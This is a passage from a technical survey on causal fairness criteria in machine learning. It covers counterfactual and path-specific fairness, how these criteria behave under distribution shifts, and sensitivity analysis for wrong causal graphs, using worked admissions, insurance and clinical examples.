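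A direct penalty for violating equalized odds helped, but the network still relied somewhat on sex. In another approach, Makar and D'Amour reweighted the training data so that sex and pneumonia were unrelated, then penalised any remaining link between sex and the network's internal representation. This was more stable and came closer to equalized odds. They think small samples explain much of the difference. A direct penalty has to compare women and men separately among the ill and the healthy, but the networks trained on 64 images at a time, so each batch would have contained only about two ill men on average.

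Makar and D'Amour created the shifts by selecting patients from one dataset, so the images for each combination of sex and disease stayed the same. The experiment therefore supports their training method but doesn't show how it would perform at a hospital with different X-ray machines.

Reweighting can also go wrong. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) found in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that balancing the training data often fails to remove the unwanted dependence from the causal graph and can interfere with other corrections such as regularization. They recommend consulting the graph before balancing the data.

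### Gaps that an ideal model would also have

A developer may want to know where a fairness gap comes from before asking whether it will transfer. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses graphs to work out which gaps would remain even with an ideal model, whose score equals the true probability of the outcome given its inputs. The analysis resembles the one for transfer, but it compares groups instead of sites.

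| How the groups differ | Guaranteed if the ideal model ignores group | Guaranteed if the ideal model uses group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only in their features, which cause the outcome | Sufficiency | Sufficiency |
| Only in their base rates, and the outcome causes the features | Equalized odds | Sufficiency |
| In the other ways studied | Neither | Sufficiency |

Unequal error rates are therefore weak evidence that a model is bad, even when the data are plentiful and representative. The table also shows that giving a model group membership can change which criterion it meets. Suppose a disease is more common in men but produces the same symptoms in both sexes. An ideal model that uses only the symptoms meets equalized odds. If it also uses the patient's sex, it gives men higher scores than women with the same symptoms, so it now meets sufficiency but no longer meets equalized odds. Pfohl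 and colleagues assume that accurate predictions for every group serve the model's purpose, and they stress that this is not always true.

They propose "controlled evaluation" to explain the gaps. It uses the same kind of reweighting as Schrouff and colleagues' test on the skin data, but compares groups instead of sites. If one group is older than the rest, the analyst reweights the whole population to match that group's age mix. If the model then has the same error rate on the reweighted population as on the group, age explains the gap. If the group's error rate is still higher, something else is contributing.

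What to control for depends on the graph. For a model that ignores group, controlling for the features explains every gap between groups if the groups differ only in features that cause the outcome. Controlling for the outcome explains every gap if the groups differ only in base rates and the outcome causes the features. But a bad model can pass these checks too. For example, a model might do poorly on older patients in every group because its developers trained it on too few of them, and someone running the check would still attribute the gap to age.

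Simulations generally agreed with the theory. Pfohl and colleagues then used US census data to compare racial and ethnic groups on two prediction tasks. Knowing a person's group only slightly improved predictions of whether they earned more than \$50,000, and differences in features explained more of the gaps. Knowing the group improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every group, and differences in features generally did not explain the gaps. The true causal graph is unknown in both cases, but the results suggest that people with the same recorded features are more alike across groups in income than in insurance coverage.

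Pfohl and colleagues also studied data that leave some people out. Here the source is the people in the records, and the target is the whole population. If inclusion depends only on features or only on group, an ideal model that uses both features and group stays calibrated by group in the whole population. If inclusion depends on the outcome together with features or group, even sufficiency can fail. A bank's model is therefore more likely to stay calibrated by group across all applicants if the bank based past loans only on recorded credit scores than if loan officers also acted on unrecorded signs of who would repay.

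### When removing group information helps

Parikh and colleagues distinguished between removing group information from a network's representation overall and removing it only among people with the same outcome. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) asked when removing group information overall can improve accuracy for each group.

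Jones and colleagues define two goals for removing group information from a network's representation of its input. Removal is effective if an ordinary network would have used the group information and the corrected one doesn't. It is harmless if the corrected representation keeps everything in the input that helps to predict the outcome in the test data. They prove that no method can achieve both goals when the training and test data have the same distribution. An ordinary network uses group information only if it helps to predict the outcome in the training data. If the test data have the same distribution, the information helps there too, so removing it can't be harmless.

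So removal can help only if the link between group and outcome disappears after training. Jones and colleagues tested whether removal helps in practice with 660 training runs on five sets of medical images. They treated the original data as unbiased and made biased copies by altering one group's data. Some copies had corrupted images, some had wrong labels, and some lacked part of the group's cases, which changed its base rate. They trained networks on each version and tested them on unbiased data.

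When the training data were unbiased, removing group information left accuracy for both groups about the same or reduced it. When the training data were biased, removing this information helped the disadvantaged group only if the bias was in the images and the network could easily tell the groups apart. It helped little when the bias came from wrong labels or changed base rates. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, accuracy fell substantially for both, perhaps because the network also discarded signs of disease.

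The weak result for changed base rates matches Makar and D'Amour's experiment, in which a penalty for violating demographic parity also failed when prevalence changed. Both experiments used artificial shifts. Jones and colleagues point out that realistic tests are difficult because a team that had unbiased data could simply train on it.

### Learning which condition applies

All of this work requires someone to supply a causal structure. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to infer the relevant part from data collected in several environments, such as different hospitals. Their method, published in October 2026, considers three conditions that a learned representation $Z$ of the features might meet:

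$$Z \perp S \mid Y, \qquad Y \perp S \mid Z, \qquad Z \perp S.$$

Each condition suits a different causal structure. Behnam and Wang reason that a representation can meet the right condition and still predict well, but can meet a wrong one only by discarding useful information. During training, their method measures how badly the representation violates each condition and puts most of the penalty on the least violated one.

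On simulated data from three environments, the method identified the true structure in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 samples and at least 95% with 5,000. On data generated from published causal networks, it succeeded in 75% to 95% of runs. Results were unreliable with only two environments, so a developer with data from one source and one other site could not rely on the method.

The evidence on accuracy is less convincing. In one experiment, a network sorted handwritten digits into two classes. The digits' colours predicted the class well in the training data but were misleading in the test data. The method classified 45% correctly, compared with 27% for ordinary training. But random guessing would get about half right, so the network was still relying on colour. A method that assumed the correct structure got only 10%, which suggests that knowing the structure isn't enough if the training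 procedure can't enforce the condition.

On three collections of images with varied styles or sources, the new method was 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate on unseen types of image than the other methods tested. Behnam and Wang chose the strength of the penalty by looking at accuracy on the test images, so the gains would probably be smaller in practice. On the collection where they examined the choice of structure, none of the three conditions held exactly.

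These experiments measured accuracy, not fairness. The three conditions resemble those of Singh and colleagues, but they leave out the group. Suppose a sign of disease appears in 60% of ill women and 80% of ill men at one hospital, and in 80% of ill women and 60% of ill men at another. If half of the ill patients at each hospital are women, the sign appears in 70% of ill patients at both, so it meets the condition $Z \perp S \mid Y$. A model that flags everyone with the sign would still miss more ill women than ill men at the first hospital, and more ill men than ill women at the second. To make equalized odds transfer, the method would have to enforce the condition within each group, which requires enough data on every group in every environment.

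## Criteria based on the effect of the sensitive attribute

Suppose a university ranks applicants by adding up a test score, an interview rating and 10 points for living in the city. Applicants in group 0 average 88 points and those in group 1 average 71. Four things produce this gap:

| Cause | Points lost by group 1 |
| --- | --- |
| Poorly funded schools leave applicants less prepared for the test | 6 |
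| Fewer applicants can afford test coaching | 4 |
| Interviewers see names and mark down those typical of group 1 | 2 |
| Only 30% live in the city, compared with 80% of group 0 | 5 |

Group membership causes the losses from schools, coaching and names. Its link to where applicants live comes instead from where earlier generations settled, which affects both. Unlike demographic parity, causal criteria distinguish between these two relationships.

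### Four ways to judge the same gap

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require a model to treat each person the same way it would have if they had belonged to another group. Checking this takes three steps. As an example, an applicant from group 1 lives outside the city and has a preparation level of 58, a test score of 57 and an interview rating of 19.

1. Infer the applicant's background factors. Group 1 averages 54 for preparation and 18 for interviews, so this applicant is 4 points better prepared than average and interviews 1 point better. Lack of coaching would have cut the test score to 54, so the applicant also had 3 points of luck.
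2. Change the group to 0 and keep those factors.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on the group. Preparation becomes 64, the test score 67 and the interview rating 21.

The total rises from 76 to 88, so the university's formula violates counterfactual fairness by 12 points.

Path-specific fairness removes the effect of the group only along paths that people consider unfair. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2017), Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect along such paths and train models under a constraint that limits it. Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) describes how to calculate the effect by changing the group along the chosen paths and keeping it fixed elsewhere. If the university accepts differences in preparation as legitimate, the applicant's preparation stays at 58 while the coaching and interview penalties disappear. The total becomes 82, so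 the violation is 6 points.

Some path-specific effects can't be calculated from data. Suppose schools provided the coaching instead of private tutors. The university would then need to know how an applicant would do with one school's coaching and another's preparation, but nobody attends both. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) calls this problem a "recanting witness". The witness in this example is the applicant's school, a variable that would have to take two values at once.

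Kilbertus and colleagues propose a narrower criterion based on a proxy $P$, an observable sign of the group such as a name. A model shows no proxy discrimination if

$$P(R \mid do(P=p)) = P(R \mid do(P=p')) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } p'.$$

Here, changing the name on an application changes the score by 2 points. Hiding names from the model would not remove this effect, because the interview ratings already reflect the names. To remove it, the model has to use the name to add the 2 points back.

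The remaining approach measures each part of the gap. Plečko and Bareinboim develop it in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022). As *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains, their standard graph contains the sensitive attribute, the outcome, the mediators $W$ through which the attribute acts, and other variables that it does not affect. Let $W$ be preparation and test score, and let $R(0, W(1))$ be the total an applicant would get if interviewers treated them as a member of group 0 but their preparation and test score stayed as they are in group 1. In average scores, the definitions that *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) takes from earlier work by Zhang and Bareinboim give

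$$\text{Direct} = E[R(1) \mid A=1] - E[R(0,W(1)) \mid A=1] = 71 - 73 = -2$$

$$\text{Indirect} = E[R(0,W(1)) \mid A=1] - E[R(0) \mid A=1] = 73 - 83 = -10$$

$$\text{Spurious} = E[R(0) \mid A=1] - E[R(0) \mid A=0] = 83 - 88 = -5$$

The terms in the middle cancel, so the three effects add up to the whole gap of −17. The effects can also have opposite signs and so offset each other in the overall gap. In a hiring example from *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), a direct effect lowers women's chance of being hired by one sixth and a spurious effect raises it by the same amount.

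The criteria therefore demand different corrections:

| Criterion | Points to add for group 1 | Gap that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No proxy discrimination by name | 2 | 15 |
| Path-specific fairness, accepting preparation | 6 | 11 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 12 | 5 |
| Equal average scores, which demographic parity requires | 17 | 0 |

Which paths count as unfair is an ethical choice that depends on the setting, as *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) notes. Counterfactual fairness requires no such choice because all paths count as unfair under it, but it still permits the 5-point gap that comes from where applicants live.

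Kusner and colleagues tested their criterion on survey data about 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. One of their models estimated how race and sex affect these two inputs, removed that effect, and predicted grades from what remained. Its typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used race, sex and both inputs, and 0.894 for one that used only the two inputs. The gain in fairness is harder to judge because the team tested for it with data simulated from their own causal model, which shows only what happens if that model is right.

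### Which changes the criteria withstand

Kusner and colleagues also give an example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers like red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let $U$ be aggressiveness, and suppose a person's liking for red cars is

$$X = 2A + U.$$

An insurer that sets prices by $X$ alone charges group 1 more for the same driving. If it uses $R = X - 2A$ instead, $R$ equals $U$ for each person, whatever their group, so the model is counterfactually fair.

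The equality still holds if the groups change in size or the distribution of $U$ changes, because it holds for every value of $U$. It also holds if aggressive driving starts to cause more accidents, since the criterion doesn't involve accidents. Counterfactual fairness therefore survives demographic shifts, concept shifts and some covariate shifts.

It fails if the effect of the group changes. Suppose red cars come into fashion in group 1, so that $X = 3A + U$. The insurer's model now gives $R = U + A$, and each member of group 1 gets an output one unit higher than they would have got in group 0.

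Records of groups, features and outputs can't show that this has happened. Suppose the equation stays at $X = 2A + U$, but group 1's new customers are more aggressive drivers, which shifts that group's distribution of $U$ up by one unit. In each group, $X$ and $R$ then have the same distributions as after the change in fashion. But the model is counterfactually fair, because each person's output still equals their own $U$. Accident records could help to tell the two cases apart, but only if the relation between aggressive driving and accidents has stayed the same.

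The admissions example shows how the criteria differ. Suppose the university adds the points its chosen criterion requires and does not change the formula afterward.

| Later change | No proxy discrimination | Path-specific fairness | Counterfactual fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group sizes change, or more of group 1 move to the city | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The link between scores and later success changes | Survives | Survives | Survives |
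| Group 1's schools get better funding | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Test coaching becomes free | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Interviewers stop seeing names | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In each failure, the university overcorrects by continuing to add points for a disadvantage that has shrunk or disappeared. A criterion that covers fewer paths survives more changes, but this pattern depends on the effects being additive. If coaching helped well-prepared applicants more, better schools could also change the effect of coaching and violate path-specific fairness.

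Kusner and colleagues prove that a model meets counterfactual fairness if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute does not affect. This approach is more robust because it needs no correction that could go out of date, so it fails only if the attribute begins to affect one of the model's inputs. But few useful inputs qualify, and the university would be left with only the city bonus.

Criteria that limit an average effect are less stable. Suppose that belonging to group 1 lowers scores by 2 points for applicants in the city and by 10 points for those elsewhere. With 30% in the city, the average reduction is 7.6 points, and adding 7.6 points to every score in group 1 makes the average effect zero. City applicants then score 5.6 points more than they would have in group 0, and the others 2.4 points less. If the share in the city rises to half and no mechanism changes, the average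 reduction falls to 6 points and the correction is 1.6 points too large.

Kusner and colleagues reject average criteria for a related reason. Strong discrimination against half of a group and in favour of the other half can average to zero. The parts of a decomposition also depend on the population. In the original example, the same move to the city would shrink the spurious effect from 5 points to 3.

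### When counterfactual fairness implies a statistical criterion

Nobody can observe what score an applicant would have got in another group, but Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) show in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that counterfactual fairness sometimes implies a criterion that can be tested with ordinary data. They study counterfactual invariance, which requires a model's output to stay the same when a chosen variable changes. Counterfactual fairness is the case where that variable is a sensitive attribute.

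Let $X_A^\perp$ be the part of the features that the attribute does not affect. A counterfactually fair model can depend only on this part, so any independence between $X_A^\perp$ and $A$ carries over to the model's output. D-separation then gives three results for cases in which something other than a direct effect links group and outcome:

| Causal structure | What counterfactual fairness implies |
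| --- | --- |
| The outcome causes the features | Equalized odds |
| The features cause the outcome, and a hidden common cause links group and outcome | Demographic parity |
| The features cause the outcome, and selection into the data links group and outcome | Equalized odds, if the link is purely spurious |

When the outcome causes the features, every path from $A$ to $X_A^\perp$ passes through $Y$, and conditioning on $Y$ blocks it. With a hidden common cause $C$, the path is $X_A^\perp \to Y \leftarrow C \to A$, which the collider $Y$ already blocks. When the data include only selected people, selection opens a path from $Y$ to $A$, and conditioning on $Y$ blocks it. "Purely spurious" means that, given $X_A^\perp$ and the group, the other features add no information about the outcome.

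These implications run in one direction only. Bhadane and colleagues' coin-tossing committee, for example, meets demographic parity but not counterfactual fairness.

Veitch and colleagues also connect the criterion to accuracy on new data. They consider targets where the causal mechanisms and the overall base rate are the same as in the source, but the non-causal link between group and outcome may be stronger, weaker or reversed. They prove that the most accurate counterfactually fair model in the source is also the most accurate such model in every one of these targets. If the outcome causes the features, the proof uses Bayes' rule:

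$$P(Y \mid X_A^\perp) = \frac{P(X_A^\perp \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{\sum_y P(X_A^\perp \mid Y=y)\,P(Y=y)}.$$

The left-hand side is the best fair score, and it stays the same because nothing on the right-hand side changes. If the features cause the outcome, the theorem holds only if the link is purely spurious, and with a hidden common cause, the effects on the outcome must also be additive. The theorem doesn't cover changes to a mechanism, such as the one from $2A$ to $3A$.

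The best counterfactually fair model may not be the best model overall. Suppose a disease causes a rash only in women, and at every hospital any patient with the rash has the disease. A counterfactually fair model must still ignore the rash, because a woman who has it would not have had it as a man. Veitch and colleagues prove that the fair model has the lowest worst-case error when the link between the sensitive attribute and the outcome is purely spurious and the data contain more than one outcome in each group, but not in general.

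They tested the theory on product reviews with BERT, an older language model. In one test, they altered the words "the" and "and" so that their spelling correlated with the star rating, then trained models to predict the rating. The rating causes the text here, so under the theory, the appropriate penalty is one for violating equalized odds. With that penalty at its best setting, switching the spelling changed at most 1.4% of predictions. With a penalty for violating demographic parity, at least 2.8% changed, and accuracy fell. In another test where the label caused the text, the demographic-parity penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment than it was with no penalty. These results support matching the penalty to the causal structure, though the tests varied spelling or sentiment, which are much easier to change than a person's race.

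### When the two kinds of criterion coincide

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, go further and give conditions under which a statistical criterion is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. They describe three ways in which data can be biased:

| Bias | Example | Equivalent criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement error | Police record more of one group's crimes | Demographic parity |
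| Selection on the outcome | Ill people and richer people are more likely to have lab tests | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the features | A bank has records only for certain kinds of customer | Sufficiency, which they call calibration |

The equivalences assume that the link between group and outcome is purely spurious, that nothing causes both the group and the other variables, and that the data satisfy faithfulness. The proof that fairness implies the criterion again uses d-separation. Under measurement error, for instance, the only path between $X_A^\perp$ and $A$ is blocked by a collider at the recorded outcome, so the two are independent. The proof of the converse uses faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel each other. If a model's output is independent of the group, the group therefore can't be affecting it.

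Kilbertus and colleagues pointed out that correcting a model can violate faithfulness. For instance, the university that added 7.6 points to every score in group 1 balanced gains for city applicants against losses for the others. An equal average is therefore weak evidence of how the model treats any one person. The admissions example also breaks the assumption about common causes, since earlier generations' choices affected both group membership and where applicants live. Veitch and colleagues warn that their method discards too much information in such cases. A demographic-parity penalty would also remove the city bonus, although counterfactual fairness permits it.

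The equivalence between counterfactual fairness and sufficiency needs a further condition. In the graph for selection on the features, outcome and group are independent given $X_A^\perp$, but sufficiency conditions only on the model's output. A score equal to the true risk given $X_A^\perp$ satisfies sufficiency. A yes-or-no decision that treats people with different risks the same can be counterfactually fair and still have unequal predictive values, for the same reason that coarse scores can fail under covariate shift.

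Anthis and Veitch also study when fairness reduces accuracy. They prove that if selection biases the training data and the target is the whole population, the counterfactually fair model that is most accurate in the training data is the most accurate of all models, fair or not, in the target. Without selection, $X_A^\perp$ contains everything useful about the outcome, so using anything else would not make a model more accurate. If selection depended on the outcome, the result also requires the base rate to be the same in the training data and the target. They prove no such result for measurement error.

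Their experiment used census income records with a simulated sensitive attribute. They created each kind of bias in turn and tested on unbiased data:

| Bias in training | Ordinary model | Counterfactually fair model | Model trained on unbiased data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement error | 80.3% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on the outcome | 85.7% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on the features | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

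The fair model matched the one trained on unbiased data in the two cases that the theorem covers. In each case, it also met the predicted criterion to within 0.004 and violated the other two criteria. The experiment used biases built to fit the graphs, so it can't show how often real data fit them.

### Do these criteria lead to worse decisions?

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues argue that causal criteria can harm the people they are meant to protect. Suppose a college has 800 places and 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group 0, 600 applicants have a 90% chance of graduating and 400 have a 50% chance. In group 1, 400 have a 90% chance and 600 have a 50% chance. A lottery admits 400 people from each group, of whom 560 graduate. If the college instead admitted the 410 applicants from group 1 and the 390 from group 0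 who were most likely to graduate, it would have 716 graduates and a larger share of students from group 1. Everyone who values graduation would prefer this policy, whatever weight they give to diversity, so economists say that it Pareto dominates the lottery.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution of the data, a policy that meets counterfactual or path-specific fairness is dominated in this way. The theorem also covers counterfactual equalized odds.

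In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, where the committee saw only race and test scores, counterfactual fairness required a lottery in which everyone had the same chance of admission. Some combination of group and test score must have the highest chance of admission. Counterfactual fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance that these applicants would have had with the scores they might have got in the other group. If they might have got any score there, the average covers everyone in that group, so it can equal the highest chance only if everyone in that group has that chance. The same comparison in reverse shows that the rest of the first group has it too. If the committee also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

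The argument for a lottery fails when $X = 2A + U$, because each applicant has exactly one possible score in the other group and the committee can set admission thresholds two points apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such constant effects are rare, since race probably affects different people's scores differently. This is a fair criticism of the linear example, which makes counterfactual fairness look easier to combine with selection on merit than it usually is.

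The domination result has a more general limit, because it compares policies only by graduation and diversity. Someone who thinks each applicant has a right not to lose a place because of their race might tolerate fewer graduates to protect that right. Kusner and colleagues also argue that decisions should not aim at an outcome, such as graduation or loan repayment, if discrimination affects it. And Anthis and Veitch's theorem shows that an apparent loss of accuracy can come from biased data. None of these replies makes a lottery a good admissions policy. But Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, which is a statistical criterion. So their objection applies to imposing fairness criteria as strict constraints on decisions, and it gives no reason to prefer statistical criteria.

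A lottery meets demographic parity, equalized odds and counterfactual fairness under every shift because it ignores everything about the applicants, so durability alone is not enough.

### What would it mean to change someone's race or sex?

Anthis and Veitch describe Bob, a Black defendant whom a court has rated high risk, and ask what his life would have been like had he been white. He might have had white parents, or only more distant ancestors who were white. He might have grown up in the same mostly Black neighbourhood or a different one. Each version could give a different risk score, and Anthis and Veitch don't try to settle which is right.

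Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think there is a more basic problem than ambiguity. They compare race and sex to being Catholic. A researcher could draw arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection, then ask for the direct effect of being Catholic with both held fixed. But these practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is, so it is unclear what "Catholic" would mean without them. They make the same argument about sex, which they contrast with having attached earlobes. An official who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational, but this differs from sex discrimination because earlobes have no social significance. On this view, splitting the admissions gap into direct and indirect effects removes the social significance that makes the direct effect discriminatory.

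Kusner and colleagues reply that changing someone's race is shorthand for a set of more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if making them all together is not. Mossé and colleagues developed a similar idea in 2025, using separate causal models for a category and its parts. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid the question by intervening on proxies. For example, a researcher can change the name on a job application, and the result has a clear meaning.

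The proxy approach is clearer because it measures less. In the admissions example, swapping names would reveal 2 of the 12 points that an applicant loses because of group membership. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would not accept it as a full answer either, since they think most interpretations of such name experiments rest on the same mistake about what race is.

The objection also affects claims about which criteria survive changes in the data. Comparing $X = 2A + U$ with $X = 3A + U$ assumes that $A$ means the same thing before and after. This is reasonable for a name on a form over a few years, but better schools or fairer interviews might change what belonging to a race or sex involves. The earlier and later effects would then be effects of different things.

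## Where the causal graph comes from and what happens when it is wrong

Suppose a clinic uses bad sleep to predict depression. In each of two groups of 1,000 people, 300 sleep badly, and 90 of those have depression. Of the 700 who sleep well, 35 have it. The clinic's model flags everyone who sleeps badly, so in both groups it catches 72% of the people with depression and wrongly flags 24% of those without it. To forecast whether these rates will stay equal across the groups, the clinic needs to know whether bad sleep causes depression or depression causes bad sleep, but its records fit both causal graphs equally well.

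### Sources of a graph

Most graphs start from expert knowledge. *Causal Fairness Analysis* argues that domain experts, social scientists and policymakers all have to contribute. Its standard graph requires less from them than a full graph would, because they don't have to specify how the mediators affect one another.

Experts are most useful when timing or physics rules out one direction of causation. For instance, a camera doesn't cause a skin disease. Experts are less useful for sleep and depression, where each could plausibly cause the other. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, think people can often get a graph with few variables approximately right. But a full graph often needs untestable assumptions, most commonly that no hidden factor causes two of its variables.

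Discovery algorithms estimate the graph from data, many of them by testing which variables are independent. Suppose age and exposure to a virus are unrelated in the whole population but related among people with flu. If there are no hidden causes and no exact cancellations, this pattern arises only when age and exposure both cause flu, so both arrows must point into flu. The clinic's data contain no such pattern, so this kind of algorithm would not determine the direction of the arrow between sleep and depression.

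Other algorithms infer more of the graph by assuming a form for the equations, but this doesn't always help. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) describes data in which the outcome causes normally distributed features with a different average for each outcome. The same data could come from features that cause the outcome through a logistic regression, so even an unlimited sample would not show which causes which.

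Data from a second site can help show whether bad sleep causes depression or depression causes bad sleep. Suppose more people sleep badly at the second site, but the risk of depression is still 30% for bad sleepers and 5% for good ones. This suggests that sleep causes depression and that something has changed how people sleep. If the second site instead has more depression, but 72% of people with depression and 24% of the others still sleep badly, it is more likely that depression causes bad sleep. Both inferences rely on the principle of independent mechanisms, and neither works if the sites are alike or if several mechanisms differ.

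An experiment gives the strongest evidence about a single arrow. Researchers could randomly choose half of a group of volunteers and give them a treatment that affects only their sleep. If fewer of the treated volunteers than the untreated ones then develop depression, sleep affects depression, at least for people like the volunteers. The trial would not rule out an influence in the other direction or show whether the effect is direct. Researchers also cannot run such a trial to test an arrow from race or sex, because they cannot assign either at random.

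### The cost of one wrong arrow

Suppose the clinic's analyst believes that depression causes bad sleep, and the share of group $b$ that sleeps badly rises from 30% to 40%. Under the analyst's graph, this means that depression has become more common in $b$. That would be a prevalence shift, so the analyst promises that equalized odds will hold.

In fact, bad sleep causes depression, and an employer of many people in $b$ introduced night shifts. Now 120 of the 400 bad sleepers and 30 of the 600 good sleepers in $b$ have depression.

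| Group $b$ after the change | Analyst's forecast | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who sleep badly | 40% | 40% |
| Share with depression | 33% | 15% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 33% |

Group $a$ still has rates of 72% and 24%, so equalized odds fails. The model now wrongly flags 280 people in $b$, compared with 210 in $a$.

The sleep records alone fit both graphs, but the graphs imply different rates of depression in $b$, 15% and 33%. Diagnoses for about 100 randomly chosen members of $b$ would usually have been enough for the analyst to tell these rates apart and find the mistake.

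The opposite mistake is also harmful. An analyst who believes that bad sleep causes depression will promise that a score of 30% for bad sleepers will stay calibrated. If depression in fact causes bad sleep and becomes twice as common, half of the bad sleepers will be depressed.

Sleep and depression probably influence each other. The graphs used in this research don't allow loops, so an analyst would have to draw the two as separate variables for each week or month, which adds more arrows that could be wrong. A wrong arrow does no harm under some changes, such as when only the sizes of the groups change, because every criterion then survives whichever way the arrow points.

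### Which assumptions data can test

| Assumption | What could show that it is false |
| --- | --- |
| The independences that the graph implies among recorded variables | Source data |
| Each group has the same distribution of features at both sites | Features and group memberships from the target |
| People with the same group and outcome have the same distribution of features at both sites | Outcomes from the target as well |
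| People with the same features have the same risk at both sites | Outcomes from the target as well |
| No hidden factor affects both past decisions and outcomes | An experiment |
| How a person's features would differ if they belonged to another group | No direct test |

The second, third and fourth rows are the transfer conditions for demographic parity, equalized odds and the outcome rule. Singh and colleagues say the last two cannot be tested without outcomes from the target, and compare them to the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. A hospital with enough outcomes to test the condition for equalized odds properly can measure the gap in error rates directly.

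Features alone can sometimes refute the condition for equalized odds. Suppose a blood marker is low, medium or high in 70%, 20% and 10% of healthy people in a group, and in 10%, 20% and 70% of ill people. If the condition holds, these percentages are the same at the new site, so 20% of the group must have a medium level there, however common the disease is. A hospital that finds 40% can reject the condition without diagnosing anyone. Finding 20% would not confirm the condition, because many changes that violate it would also leave that share at 20%.

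### How wrong would an assumption have to be?

An analyst who can't test an assumption can still work out how wrong it would have to be to overturn a result. This is called sensitivity analysis, and Kilbertus and colleagues trace it back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. The analyst assumes a hidden cause of a given strength, recalculates the result, and repeats this with stronger causes until the conclusion changes. Experts then judge whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible.

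The same approach works for people missing from the data. Suppose a hospital's records cover 950 members of a group. The model flags 380 of them, including 60 of the 100 who are ill, so the acceptance rate is 40% and the true positive rate is 60%. If the records omit 20 ill people whom the model would not flag, the true positive rate for the whole group is 50%. For the acceptance rate to be ten points lower, the records would have to omit 317 people, none of whom the model would flag.

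*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that does such calculations for three problems. The recorded outcome may be a poor proxy for the real one, as when performance reviews stand in for the quality of an employee's work. Some people may be missing from the data, or an organisation's other policies may affect the outcome, as when a bank's interest rates make some borrowers more likely to default. The user supplies a causal graph, the data and a limit on how severe each problem can be. The program finds the largest and smallest fairness gaps that any causal model within those limits could produce.

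One test used a model trained on census income data to meet equalized odds. If up to 5% of the recorded outcomes were wrong and up to 5% of the population were missing from the data, the true gap between groups could be as large as mathematically possible. Such a small share of errors can have this effect because some of the categories being compared are small. If a group makes up a third of the population and 10% of its members have high incomes, those high earners are only 3.3% of the population, so errors in 5% of the records could affect all of them.

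Fawkes and colleagues repeated the analysis on standard fairness datasets, using three kinds of model trained to meet various criteria. On average, demographic parity was the most robust criterion and predictive parity the most fragile, though the order varied between datasets. Errors in outcomes can't affect demographic parity. This makes it easier to measure reliably, but doesn't make it the right criterion for a given decision.

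The problems are also common. All 12 datasets that the paper's appendix classifies as relating to a real decision have at least one of the three problems, and eight have all three. But the bounds describe the worst case. A 5% error rate spread evenly over everyone would do far less damage than one concentrated on the few people who most affect the result.

Further assumptions narrow the bounds, and a single arrow in the graph can make a large difference. Suppose 400 of 1,000 released defendants reoffend, and a tool rates 240 of those 400 and 180 of the other 600 as high risk. Police catch three quarters of the reoffenders, whatever their rating.

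| | True rate | Rate in the records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 34% |
| Positive predictive value | 57% | 43% |

The true positive rate is correct because the people caught are a fair sample of all who reoffend. Fawkes and colleagues prove that this holds in general if nobody is wrongly recorded as reoffending and the features have no arrow into the recording of offences. But if police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily and the tool uses neighbourhood as a feature, that arrow exists. Suppose police still catch 300 reoffenders, but 220 of them were rated high-risk, so the recorded true positive rate is 73%. An analyst who wrongly left out the arrow would report 73% as certain to be correct, just as they would report the 60% in the first case. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise running the analysis with few assumptions first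 and adding others later, to see which ones the result depends on.

### Hidden causes and counterfactual fairness

Kilbertus and colleagues applied sensitivity analysis to counterfactual fairness. They built a model that would be counterfactually fair if their graph were right, then supposed that a hidden factor affected two or more of the features. They measured the factor's strength by the correlation it would create between the parts of those features that the graph leaves unexplained. For each strength, they refitted the causal equations and calculated how much the model's predictions would change if people had belonged to another group. They measured unfairness as the average of the squared changes.

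One experiment used the law school data and allowed for a hidden cause affecting both earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Unfairness rose when the correlation from this cause first moved above zero, increased only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. Negative correlations raised unfairness less. The researchers suspect that the first rise comes from a slight misfit in their equations and the last from numerical problems. The second experiment, which predicted the health of UK National Health Service staff from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation, gave a similar curve.

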